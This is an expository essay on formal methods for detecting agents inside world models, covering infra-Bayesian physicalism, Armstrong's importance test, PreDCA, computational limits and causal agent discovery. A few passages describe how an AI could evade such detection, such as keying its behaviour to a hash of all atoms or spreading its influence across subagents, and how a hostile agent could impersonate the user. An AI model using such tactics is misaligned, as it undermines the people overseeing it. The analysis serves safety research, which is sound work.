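Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism starts with a list of programs. It counts the universe as running a program if the physical world would look different were the program's output different, as Kosoy explains in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Daniel Filan. The bridge transform turns this test into a calculation. This approach avoids having to choose a map from memory states to an agent's states.

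Suppose the list contains two programs, P and Q, which each output 0 or 1. The notation 10 means that P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0. The physical world is one lamp, which is on if P outputs 1 and off if P outputs 0. The calculation has five steps.

1. List the possible combinations of outputs. Kosoy and Appel call the set of combinations Γ, and here it is {00, 01, 10, 11}.
2. List the physical states, here "on" and "off", and state which pairs of outputs and physical states the hypothesis allows. It allows 10 and 11 with the lamp on, and 00 and 01 with the lamp off.
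3. Add a set α of combinations to each pair. This set is meant to contain the combinations that the physical world can't tell apart, so it has to include the combination in the pair.
4. Test each set. Replace the combination in the pair with every other member of α in turn, without changing the lamp. The hypothesis must allow every resulting pair.
5. Read off the answer. If a program has the same output in every member of α, the universe runs it according to that α.

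Take the combination 10 with the lamp on. Eight sets contain 10. Six of them also contain 00 or 01, and these fail because the hypothesis doesn't allow either with the lamp on. The other two, {10, 11} and {10}, pass. P outputs 1 throughout both, so the universe runs P. Q's output varies in {10, 11} but not in {10}, so the universe may or may not run Q.

If the lamp is unreliable, the answer becomes a probability. Leaving Q aside, if the lamp is on with probability 0.9 when P outputs 1 and 0.3 when P outputs 0, the two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", a total of 0.4. The universe therefore runs P with probability at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. This minimum would be 1 with no overlap and 0 with identical distributions.

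The method needs a hypothesis that leaves the outputs open. An ordinary probability distribution isn't open enough, so infra-Bayesian hypotheses use a set of distributions without specifying which is right. Suppose instead that the hypothesis allows only the combination 10 with the lamp on. Then {10, 11} fails, because the hypothesis rules out 11, and only {10} passes. Both programs count as running even though Q has no effect on the lamp. Kosoy says that when the transform is applied to ordinary probability distributions, the result is more or less that all programs are always running.

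Two programs' outputs can also be linked. If the lamp is on exactly when the outputs of P and Q differ, the largest set that passes with the lamp on is {01, 10}. Neither output is constant across this set, but the lit lamp still shows that they differ. Testing the programs one at a time would miss this, because the lamp can be on or off whatever P's output is, as long as Q's output is not fixed.

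A different kind of tie, in which the hypothesis treats two programs as equivalent, prevents the transform from detecting which one ran, because it compares outputs. Suppose P is the planner mouse's next move, reduced to two options, and Q is the lookup-table mouse's next move from the same position. If the hypothesis includes the fact that they always agree, the only possible output pairs are 00 and 11. A lamp that shows P's output then determines Q's as well, and the universe counts as running both. Kosoy's full criterion is less purely behavioural, since it also requires the universe to run any computations that the agent delegates to an external computer.

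The transform doesn't count copies either. Kosoy told Filan that this is deliberate. Two servers running the same program in separate rooms look like two copies, but a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors could be one or two, and she sees no clear boundary between these cases. A value learner using the transform would therefore count two people with exactly the same state and experiences as one.

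### The size of the calculation, and a revision

Listing every set α is only possible for very short lists of programs. For k programs with one-bit outputs, there are 2ᵏ combinations of outputs and 2^(2ᵏ) sets of those combinations. Two programs give 16 sets, three give 256 and ten give about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. To represent the corridor mouse, the list must include its move for each of the 25 pairs of positions. With three possible moves for each pair, there are 3²⁵ combinations, or about 850 billion, and the number of sets has about 255 billion digits.

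The transform also does not produce the list of programs. A detector would have to supply candidate agents, such as all programs up to a certain length, and then apply a criterion like Kosoy's score g to those that run. But it would not have to search for their locations. The lamp and the parts that connect it to P could be anywhere.

In the lamp example, the set {10} passed alongside {10, 11}, which left open whether the universe runs Q. A set with a single member always passes the test because it has nothing to replace, so Kosoy and Appel's transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't. They reason that a closer look at the world might reveal a detail that depends on Q, such as the lamp's temperature. This limitation leads to the monotonicity principle, which rules out preferences for fewer computations and therefore fits humans badly.

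Marcus Ogren's 2025 revision removes this restriction by keeping only the largest sets that pass, plus whatever follows from them by replacement. In the lamp example, these are {10, 11} with the lamp on and {00, 01} with the lamp off. Under the revision, the universe runs P and doesn't run Q. Ogren calls the original transform liberal and the new one conservative, and proves that the conservative version can express any consistent belief about which programs run.

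The revision also has a drawback. Suppose a hypothesis contains no information about how the lamp depends on the programs, so it allows every combination with the lamp on or off. The largest set is then all of {00, 01, 10, 11}, and the conservative transform implies that the universe runs neither program. The liberal transform would leave open whether it runs either one. With a poor world model, a detector using the conservative transform would report with confidence that there are no agents, when the correct output is that the answer is unknown.

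Under the conservative transform, learning more can add possibilities instead of removing them. In Ogren's example, which has one program and one physical state, the transform classifies the program as not running under complete ignorance, but as running once the hypothesis specifies the program's output with certainty. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in their original work and expected it to interfere with learning in some way. The framework still lacks a learning theory, which Ogren regards as its biggest gap, so nobody has yet shown how serious this problem is.

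### Looking for the most important part

A detector doesn't need to find every agent if only a few matter. In *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015), Stuart Armstrong suggests looking for the part of the world that has the most influence on the future. He imagines a slice of space-time around the moment when somebody switches on a superintelligent AI. The AI should be the most valuable thing in that slice to know about or change.

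He makes this more precise with a hypothetical agent that only wants to gather resources. In one version, a passive copy of this agent sees the whole slice and can pass a limited amount of information to an active copy. Most other agents compete for resources, so a powerful rival should be among the first things the passive copy mentions. In another version, the passive copy can change a few bits of the slice, and the detector looks at which bits it chooses. A grid of 100 cells has only 166,750 ways to change one, two or three cells. But the detector has to run the world forward after each change and work out how well an ideal resource gatherer would then do, which may be harder than finding the agent.

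Suppose the gatherer wants the cheese in the corridor to survive. One bit in the mouse's code determines whether it takes the move with the smallest or the largest distance, and changing that bit sends the mouse away from the cheese. If the corridor also has a trapdoor with a latch, changing the latch's bit may save the cheese just as well. The test can't show which of these bits belongs to an agent. Armstrong accepts that his definition doesn't identify agents exactly, but notes that anything it picks out by mistake must also be very important. One commenter thought it actually defined powerful things.

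This makes the test more useful for safety than for value learning. An ordinary person has little effect on how many resources a superintelligence can gather, so the test would rank most of the people whose preferences matter below a large asteroid. The test should also miss an AI that is content with modest results, and Armstrong suggests using that failure to define such an AI.

An AI could try to defeat the test. In Armstrong's example, it bases its behaviour on a cryptographic hash of the positions of all the atoms in the solar system. A hash is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes, so every atom would become important. He replies that the atoms matter only because of the AI and would lose their importance in a counterfactual world without it.

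The reply seems right in principle, but it requires removing the AI before the detector has located it. The detector could instead remove each candidate in turn and look for one whose removal makes all the atoms unimportant. This is feasible for 3,025 rectangles but not for 10³⁰ sets of cells. It also requires a rule for what to put in place of each removed candidate.

The AI might also create many independent subagents to spread its importance among them. Armstrong would then look for an earlier time when the importance was concentrated. A sudden jump in importance from one place to another would suggest that an agent had created a subagent. If changing the original agent's goals is still valuable after the jump, that agent probably still controls the subagent.

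### Agents that could have prevented the search

PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that adopts its user's goals, narrows the search to precursors of the AI. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run. An engineer who has to press a button to start the AI is a precursor because she could have chosen not to press it, while someone who never had any way to prevent the AI from running is not.

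The definition excludes agents whose existence depends on what the AI does. As in Hibbard's design, the AI can't benefit from altering people to make them easier to please, because the altered versions don't count. But anyone born because of the AI's actions doesn't count either.

Kosoy admits a problem with the counterfactual in this definition. To consider what would happen if H followed another policy, the framework keeps only the parts of the hypothesis in which H does so. If the engineer is certain to press the button under the hypothesis, no such parts exist, and the resulting empty hypothesis doesn't determine whether the AI would run. The definition can therefore miss people who were certain to create the AI.

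She suggests fixing this by considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that take only slightly longer to describe, such as one that leaves open whether the engineer presses the button. She also thinks that hypotheses with this problem may be complex enough to have little weight. She gives no proof for either suggestion, and one of her main concerns is that the definition of precursors may have major conceptual holes.

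Even if the definition works, it may include far too many agents. Kosoy's examples are every human who ever lived and perhaps some earlier hominids. She proposes finding the user among them by measuring which agents can exchange information with the AI, and how quickly.

The measurement replaces the AI's action at some moment with a random one and calculates how much information an agent's later observations contain about it. If the AI displays one of eight symbols with equal probability, a user who can see the screen receives 3 bits. If half of the symbols make the window bright, a neighbour who can see only whether it is bright receives 1 bit. The same calculation with the roles swapped gives the amount of information the AI's observations contain about the agent's actions.

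The AI's future causal cone contains the agents it can affect after it starts. Its past causal cone contains the agents that can affect it before some later time t. As a first approximation, the user is the precursor that is in both cones at the smallest t. If the user replies within five seconds and the neighbour complains after two days, only the user is in both cones at t = 1 minute.

The reverse direction is less reliable because the AI's sensors don't record every nerve signal in the user's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing t at a value where only the user should qualify, then choosing the agent that exchanges the most information. This assumes that the user is the closest agent. If an automated assistant passes messages between the AI and its user, and could also have prevented the AI from running, the method may select the assistant. A hostile agent in a simulated world might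 also make itself look like the user, which is one reason PreDCA also tries to discard hypotheses that contain such agents.

### Checking a location that somebody supplies

The search takes the least computation when there is only one candidate, as when a physicalist AI looks for itself, because it already has its own source code. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the AI can check whether a hypothetical universe runs this code with the inputs that the AI has received. If changing the code's response to a red room would make no difference to that universe, the hypothesis doesn't predict that the AI sees a red room.

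Someone may know where a person is, even though nobody has the person's source code. Specifying one of the 3,025 rectangles takes 12 bits, and labelling every cell in the grid takes 200. Given both the rectangle and the labels, the detector only has to calculate one score instead of searching through 10⁶⁰ readings. If the location is only approximate, the detector can search nearby rectangles. At most 81 rectangles have all four sides within one cell of the supplied ones, and at most 625 have them within two.

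This approach requires the supplied location to correspond to a place in the program's memory. Pointing at a person in a room doesn't identify the bits that represent the person in a learned world model. One way to start looking for them is to have the person press a key at random moments and find which bits change at the same times. Those bits may represent the key, the finger or the nerve that moves the finger, so the detector still has to work backwards to the part that decides to press the key.

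A correct check confirms that there is an agent at that location, but we learn nothing from it about the rest of the world. Hibbard's list of humans has the same limitation, so finding people missing from it requires searching the remaining candidates.

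## Bounding time, memory and program length

A search for agents always ends if we limit the length and running time of the candidates it tests. A candidate is a program that reads the environment program's memory and returns what the supposed agent observes and does at each step. We ask whether any candidate of at most k bits runs within T steps and scores at least s, instead of asking whether the environment program contains an agent. An algorithm must be able to compute the score, as it can for the comparison of agents and devices with a finite list of goals.

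### Brute force and its cost

The following procedure answers the bounded question for any environment program:

1. Run the environment program for T steps and record its memory after each one.
2. List every string of at most k bits.
3. Run each string as a program on the record. Discard it if it hasn't finished after T steps, or if its output isn't a list of observations and moves.
4. Compute the score of each remaining candidate, and answer "yes" at the first score of s or more.
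5. If the list runs out, answer "no".

Every stage of the procedure ends, so the question is decidable. If the observer's actions affect the run, the detector repeats the procedure for each sequence of actions. With five possible cheese positions for each of ten actions, there are 5¹⁰ sequences, or about 9.8 million.

The procedure quickly becomes impractical as k grows, because there are 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of at most k bits. At one millisecond per candidate, checking them all takes about 70 years for k = 40 and about 71,000 years for k = 50. A million computers would finish k = 50 in 26 days but would need 73 years for k = 60. These times assume that T is at most a million steps, which a computer running a billion steps per second can complete in a millisecond. With T = 10⁹, the worst case for k = 40 rises to about 70,000 years.

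### Substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity

Kosoy's score subtracts K(U), which no algorithm can compute. The simplest substitute is the length of the shortest program that computes U within T steps, which a detector can find by trying them all. But this ignores any program that is even one step too slow. Leonid Levin's measure trades time against length instead. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives it as

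Kt(x) = min [ ℓ(p) + log₂ time(p) ], over all programs p that output x

Suppose a 30-bit program outputs x after 2⁴⁰ steps and a 50-bit program does so after 2¹⁰ steps. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its step count gives 70 for the first and 60 for the second, so the longer program has the lower, and therefore better, score.

A program that simply prints x gives an upper limit B on Kt(x). To beat it, a program of ℓ bits must finish in fewer than 2^(B−ℓ) steps. Kt is therefore computable, because there are only finitely many programs to run, each for a limited time.

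Levin's universal search uses the same trade-off to solve problems. It runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time, and checks every output. The 50-bit program in the example runs for 2¹⁰ steps, so the search finds x after about 2⁶⁰ steps in total, or 37 years at a billion steps per second. In agent detection, the programs would output candidates, and the search would check each one by calculating its score. Nobody would have to choose k or T in advance, but the search would never return "no". Hutter considers universal search inapplicable in this form because its running time includes huge constants. He credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which use a carefully chosen programming language and reuse subroutines from easier problems.

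Schmidhuber also defined the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps has weight 2^(−ℓ)/t. In the earlier example, three environment programs had 10, 12 and 13 bits, and only the 12-bit one contained an agent. Under the simplicity prior, the probability of an agent was about 18%. If the 10-bit program takes 2²⁰ steps and the others take 2¹⁰ each, the weights under this speed prior are in the ratio 1:256:128, and the probability rises to about 66%.

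Doubling the running time adds only the same penalty as one extra bit of program length. A planner that is 100 bits shorter than a lookup table therefore keeps its advantage unless it is 2¹⁰⁰ times slower. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) prove that their variant of the speed prior can predict random sequences whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, but computing this variant can take doubly exponential time. For Schmidhuber's original speed prior, they prove good prediction only for deterministic sequences and leave the random case open.

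The easiest substitute to compute is description length in a fixed code. For the corridor, two bits could choose between "go to", "avoid", "stay next to" and "keep left of", and three more could name a cell or the cheese. Every goal then takes 5 bits, but the detector is limited to goals the code can express. For longer descriptions, a standard file compressor can stand in for K. Hutter warns that the accuracy of such approximations is hard to assess and that most of the theory's theorems no longer hold for them. Zip, for example, finds almost no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

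These errors can raise or lower Kosoy's score. If the detector overestimates K(U), the score falls and the detector may miss an agent. If it overestimates the length of the policies in the baseline, a candidate's success looks rarer than it is, and the detector may report an agent where there is none.

### Criteria that include resources

A criterion can also account for resources directly. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality ranks programs by how well they do on one particular machine. At each step the program has a fixed time to choose an action, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and if it is late the machine takes a default action. A program can rank first even if a faster machine could run a better one.

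In 2012, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went further and made the environment itself compute the agent. They define the value of an agent by

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all πₜ

Here πₜ is the agent's code and memory at step t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces πₜ from the earlier states. The utility u lies between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs of at most l bits. The environment determines how much computing the agent can do, so the formula needs no time limit. It needs the length limit l because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long.

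In Orseau and Ring's example, the agent is a square of cells in a cellular automaton, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern they call its "heart" survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to learn to avoid them. A detector could combine this utility with Kosoy's score. A 3-by-3 square has 512 possible initial patterns. If only two of them, the candidate and one other, keep the heart alive for at least as long as the candidate does in the same surroundings, g is 8 bits. A pattern that reacts too slowly fails to keep the heart alive, so the score accounts for time without a separate penalty.

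This works only if the detector knows which cells to examine. Orseau and Ring point out that the boundary between agent and environment may blur soon after the first step, and that the agent may drift away from its original cells. They ask where the boundary is but don't answer the question.

Kosoy's score can account for time if its baseline allows only policies that compute each move within t steps. The difficult case was a program that finds the best policy by brute force, which scores low because its description is short. If t is too small for the search, the short description no longer counts, and the score can rise to reflect how rare such success is among fast policies. If t is large enough, the short description limits the score again, so the score means little unless t is stated with it.

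### How hard the bounded questions are

Complexity classes sort decidable questions by how much time or memory they take as the input gets longer. P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, for example in n² steps for an input of n bits. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE allows polynomial memory and unlimited time, and EXPTIME allows exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, but not that any of these classes is smaller than the next. A question is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every question in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

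| Question about an environment program | Class |
|---|---|
| Does it reach the mouse's code within T steps, with T in unary? | In P |
| Does it reach the mouse's code within T steps, with T in binary? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can some sequence of actions make it reach the mouse's code within T steps, with T in unary? | NP-complete |
| Does it ever reach the mouse's code, if it has m bits of memory and m is in unary? | PSPACE-complete |

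Unary notation writes T as a row of T ones, while binary needs only about log₂ T digits. The number 2¹⁰⁰ has 101 binary digits, but no computer could run a program for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. No shortcut works for every program. If an algorithm could always predict what a program does within T steps, in time polynomial in the number of binary digits of T, then for large T a program could run that algorithm on itself, get the prediction long before step T, and do the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

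The NP-complete question is close to the problem of detecting malware that compresses or encrypts its code to hide it, then unpacks and executes it. In *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, Bueno, Compton and colleagues prove that detecting this behaviour is undecidable without limits and NP-complete with a time limit written in unary. Their hard case is a program that reads a true or false value for each variable of a logical formula and unpacks only if the values make the formula true. The program could start a mouse instead of unpacking, with the observer putting cheese on the left for "true" and on the right for "false". A detector would then have to find out whether the formula has a solution. This is satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ sequences of actions, and trying them all at a millisecond each would take about 36,000 years.

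Recognising later versions of a known program can be just as hard. In 2003, Diomidis Spinellis described a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a record of whether any values have satisfied the formula so far. Each new generation tests the formula on the values given by the counter's binary digits, updates the record and adds 1 to the counter. For example, the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀" is false for counter values 0 and 1, true for 2 and false for 3. The original virus starts with the record "false" and the counter at 0, so the fourth generation carries "true" and 4. To decide whether this version descends from the original, a detector has to determine whether any values satisfy the formula. An agent that rewrites its own code could pose the same problem.

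Spinellis concludes that identifying viruses of bounded length is NP-complete, but his argument shows only that it is NP-hard. A solution of the formula would be a short certificate for the virus he constructs, but he doesn't show that every virus of bounded length has one.

With a memory limit, the detector can determine whether a program will ever reach the mouse's code, even if there is no time limit. A program with m bits of memory must repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps, so if it hasn't reached the mouse's code by then, it never will. The detector needs only m more bits to count the steps, which is why the question is in PSPACE, but the count may take far too long. Bueno and colleagues use this method to prove that unpacking is decidable with limited memory, and they concede that on real computers it would take many orders of magnitude longer than the lifetime of the universe.

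Some criteria compare a candidate with the best possible policy, so the detector has to solve the candidate's planning problem. If the mouse in the five-cell corridor can see everything, the detector can work backwards from the last move, and for 20 moves it has to evaluate only 25 × 3 × 20 = 1,500 combinations of positions, move and time. If the mouse is in the dark and can only smell whether the cheese is in the next cell, its best move may depend on everything it has done and smelled. With three possible moves and two possible smells at each step, there are 6²⁰ histories, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete under partial observation, but in P if the planner sees the whole state.

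### Rice's theorem for circuits

Kosoy's g avoids the search for a best policy, but it requires counting the policies that do at least as well as the candidate's. A Boolean circuit, which is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, can represent this count. The circuit has no loops, so it always finishes. It takes a policy written as n bits and outputs 1 if that policy does at least as well as the candidate's. The count is the number of inputs for which it outputs 1. In the earlier example with three binary choices and one successful policy, that is one input out of eight.

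Borchert and Stephan (1996), in *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, study such counts in general by choosing a set A of whole numbers and asking whether the number of inputs for which a circuit outputs 1 belongs to A. They prove that this question is UP-hard for every A except the empty set and the set of all whole numbers. UP is the part of NP in which every "yes" has exactly one certificate. It includes the factoring question "Does this number have a prime factor below a given limit?", because each number has only one prime factorisation. A fast algorithm for any of these UP-hard questions could therefore be used to factor large numbers quickly, which would break widely used encryption.

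The proof uses two neighbouring numbers, n and n + 1, exactly one of which is in A. For the question "Is the count exactly 1?", these can be 1 and 2. The proof constructs a circuit that always outputs 1 for the candidate's own policy, and outputs 1 for one other input only if that input encodes a prime factorisation with a factor below a million. The count is then 1 or 2, so a detector that could tell whether the candidate's policy is the only good one would also determine whether such a factor exists.

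Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* extends the result from one certificate to any fixed number. It also uses the stronger fact that the question is coNP-hard when A is finite and not empty, as it is here. (coNP contains the questions in which every "no" has a short certificate.) These theorems cover only counts, not all behaviour as Rice's theorem does. Boaz Barak and colleagues conjectured a broader analogue in work on program obfuscation.

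Other analogues concern how a program moves between its states. They represent the program as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow from each state to the next. A program with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ points, although a small circuit may compute all the arrows. In *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs*, Gamard, Guillon and colleagues (2023) restate an earlier theorem that, for deterministic programs, any question first-order logic can express about these arrows is trivial, NP-hard or coNP-hard. One such question is whether some state leads to itself, which would mean the world can freeze. They also extend the result to a richer logic that can express "this state eventually leads to that one". This extension requires the question to have infinitely many "yes" cases and infinitely many "no" cases among graphs that resemble trees.

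Knowing something about the program in advance doesn't necessarily help. Geniet, Goubault-Larrecq and Perrot (2026), in *Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions*, add a promise about the graph, such as that every state has exactly one successor. The question stays hard if the promise still holds whenever two graphs that satisfy it are put side by side. Otherwise, it can become easy. For example, if the graph is promised to contain either every possible arrow or none, checking a single pair of states shows which.

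The complexity class also depends on how the program updates its parts. For one updating schedule, *Foundations of block-parallel automata networks* (2025) proves that finding any given pattern of transitions is PSPACE-hard, while deciding whether every state has a different successor is only coNP-complete. None of these theorems covers a score like g. The logics involved can describe patterns of transitions, but Gamard and colleagues note that even the richer one can't express that all states have the same number of successors.

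### Analyses that may answer "unknown"

All these hardness results concern the worst case and exact answers. A detector can often do better by using approximate descriptions of a program's states. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on such descriptions instead of exact values. Consider a program that starts with x = 0, adds 4 to x after each action, and starts the mouse if x equals some number c. An analysis that records only whether x is odd or even gives these results:

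| Value of c | Analysis | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The mouse never starts | The mouse never starts |
| 8 | Unknown | The mouse starts after two actions |
| 6 | Unknown | The mouse never starts |

At first x is even, and adding 4 to an even number gives another even number, so the description "x is even" holds at every later step. The analysis can therefore rule out 7 forever, which running the program could not do, however long it ran. It can't rule out 8 or 6, because both are even. Running the program for two actions shows that x reaches 8. A finer description rules out 6, since x is always divisible by 4 and 6 is not. The remainder argument for x³ + y³ + z³ = 4 uses the same method.

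Such an analysis is sound, meaning that whenever it reports that the mouse never starts, the report is correct. To stay sound, it must sometimes answer "unknown". An analysis that tracked only the smallest and largest possible values of x would find that x is 0 or more and answer "unknown" in all three cases.

Bueno and colleagues describe how hardware engineers used abstraction and better search methods to make similar problems manageable. The first model checkers, which listed states one at a time, could handle about 16 one-bit memory elements. Treating sets of states as units raised the limit to about 66, and leaving out details of the design raised it to about 500. By the early 2010s, a method that learned facts about the transitions as it searched could handle about 5,000.

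A detector can also run faster if it accepts false positives. Spinellis points out that flagging every program that contains his virus's replication code, whatever the formula and counter, takes only linear time. The crude detector does the same for agents, flagging the mouse's code even where it never runs. Such false positives may be acceptable for safety, but a value learner using this detector would give weight to the preferences of mice that never exist.

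Ruling out unknown agents is harder than ruling out the mouse, because there is no single line of code to check. The analysis would have to show that no candidate scores s or more in any state that fits the description. A coarser description leaves more candidates possible, so the answer will more often be "unknown".

### What the bounds exclude

A detector that watches T steps misses an agent that starts at step T + 1. Programming such a delay takes little memory: for T = 10¹², a 40-bit counter is enough, and each doubling of T adds only one bit. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that for systems that modify themselves, any bounded check that never rejects correct evidence will pass some system at every stage while that system keeps violating the property being checked. The preprint claims only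 that such a system exists and gives no reason to think that such systems are common. Missing a late agent is also not an error if somebody only wants to know which agents exist in the next hundred years of the modelled world and the agent starts after that.

The time limit can also hide an agent that is present from the beginning. If the mouse makes one move every million steps and T is three million, the run contains only three moves. With random moves as the baseline, g is then at most 4.75 bits, so a threshold of 10 bits excludes even a perfect mouse.

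A limit on length excludes agents that take many bits to locate or interpret. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, specifying a rectangle takes 38 bits. If the limit k is 40 bits, that leaves two bits for the map from the cells' states to the agent's observations and moves, unless somebody supplies the location.

A memory limit makes detection decidable for each size of world, but not for all sizes at once. Suppose a program builds a corridor of n cells, tests candidate solutions of an equation with numbers up to n, and starts the mouse if one works. For any one n, a detector can run the program to the end and see whether the mouse starts. But whether the mouse starts for some n depends on whether the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point about AI systems using Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm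 can confirm every logical statement that is true in all finite structures.

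## Restricting the search to causal models

A detector has far fewer candidates to test if the environment program is a causal model instead of arbitrary code. A causal model is a fixed list of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from some of the other variables and from chance. The candidates are variables on this list, so the detector doesn't have to search over parts of memory and ways of reading them. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from W to V if V's rule uses W. If the arrows form no loops, a computer evaluates each variable once and stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise.

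A causal model also specifies what happens under interventions. The intervention do(W = w), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, replaces W's rule with the constant w and leaves the other rules unchanged. In the corridor, the mouse and its shadow always have the same position, so observation can't show which position causes the other. But if the detector sets the mouse's position to cell 3, the shadow appears there too, while setting the shadow's position doesn't move the mouse.

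### Systems that would change their policy

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define agency. An agent, roughly, is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the comparison in *Agents and Devices* can misclassify the rock, since it uses only the system's actual behaviour. The comparison also works poorly for a single yes-or-no choice, whose description is already too short to compress.

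Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its position (X) follows its choice only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. The arrows run D → X → U. Going right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and changing either p or q reverses the better choice:

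| p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a mechanism variable, which stands for its rule. X̃ is the iciness p, Ũ is the cheese probability q, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that the second rule responds to changes in the first. We can imagine the mouse playing many rounds and adapting its rule between them. An intervention on a mechanism lasts for all the rounds, so the mouse can learn about it. An intervention on an ordinary variable changes a single round after learning has finished, so the mouse can't adapt to it.

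The procedure for finding agents has five steps:

1. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, mechanisms included, hold all the others fixed and change W. If V's distribution changes for any setting of the others, draw an arrow from W to V.
2. For each arrow W̃ → Ṽ between mechanisms, stop W from affecting any other variable and check that Ṽ still responds to W̃.
3. Stop V from affecting any other variable instead, and check that Ṽ no longer responds to W̃.
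4. If an arrow passes both checks, call it terminal, and label V a decision and W a utility.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

In the example, D̃ responds to both X̃ and Ũ. The arrow Ũ → D̃ passes the first check because U doesn't affect any other variable. It passes the second because the mouse has no reason to react to the cheese once its choice no longer affects its position. The arrow X̃ → D̃ fails the first check because the mouse stops caring about the ice once its position has no effect on getting the cheese. So D is a decision, U is a utility, and X matters to the mouse only as a means of getting the cheese.

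The same procedure separates the corridor mouse from its shadow, because the shadow's rule is to copy the mouse however the ice and the cheese change. It also rules out the cheese as an agent, though Oesterheld's score gave the cheese some probability of having a goal. The cheese's position doesn't respond to changes in the mouse's behaviour, unless the model includes somebody who places the bait.

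### Counting the experiments

With n variables and n mechanisms, there are 2n(2n − 1) ordered pairs to test. To rule out an arrow into V, the detector has to try every combination of values for the other 2n − 1 variables and mechanisms. If each has only two settings, this takes 2²ⁿ⁻¹ experiments for each V and n × 4ⁿ in total.

| Variables (n) | Ordered pairs | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 192 |
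| 10 | 380 | About 10.5 million |
| 20 | 1,560 | About 2.2 × 10¹³ |

Of the 192 experiments for the icy floor, 32 leave the decision rule free, so the mouse has to learn the game from scratch 32 times. Two settings per mechanism are also too few in general. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no parents has 2³² possible deterministic rules, about 4.3 billion.

In reply to a reader of his forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton estimated that the procedure's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but the procedure as written takes exponentially many experiments in the worst case. It can stop at the first difference when an arrow exists, but it must try every combination when there is no arrow.

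A detector that has the program can skip much of this work. It can read the arrows between ordinary variables from the code, and if there is only one candidate decision, it needs to test only the arrows into that decision's mechanism. For the icy floor, the four rows of the first table show both of those arrows, and checking for terminal arrows takes a few more experiments. Kenton and colleagues also mention faster methods of causal discovery, which need further assumptions.

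### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the true game graph, meaning a causal graph with the decisions, the utilities and their owners labelled. The theorem has five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and the utilities they affect belongs to exactly one agent, and contains at least one decision and one utility.
- Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, under every intervention on the mechanisms.
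- When two decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- Interventions can give each variable any deterministic rule for responding to its parents.

To see why the procedure finds every decision, consider a decision D that affects a utility U. By the last assumption, the detector can make every variable on the path from D to U copy the one before it, so that U is 1 when D is 1 and the agent chooses D = 1. If the detector reverses U's rule, the agent switches to D = 0, which reveals an arrow from Ũ to D̃. If D affects nothing, all decision rules are equally good, and by the third assumption the agent doesn't switch, so the arrow is terminal.

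The converse, that everything labelled a decision really is one, follows almost immediately from the fourth assumption. The theorem therefore shows that these experiments are enough to sort the variables correctly in a world of perfectly rational agents and otherwise independent mechanisms, but it doesn't justify the definition of agency. People are not perfectly rational, but the procedure can find their decisions under weaker conditions, though it may also label other things as decisions. The list must include something the person cares about enough for it to shape their behaviour, and some available intervention must change which policy is best in a way that the person's policy can respond to.

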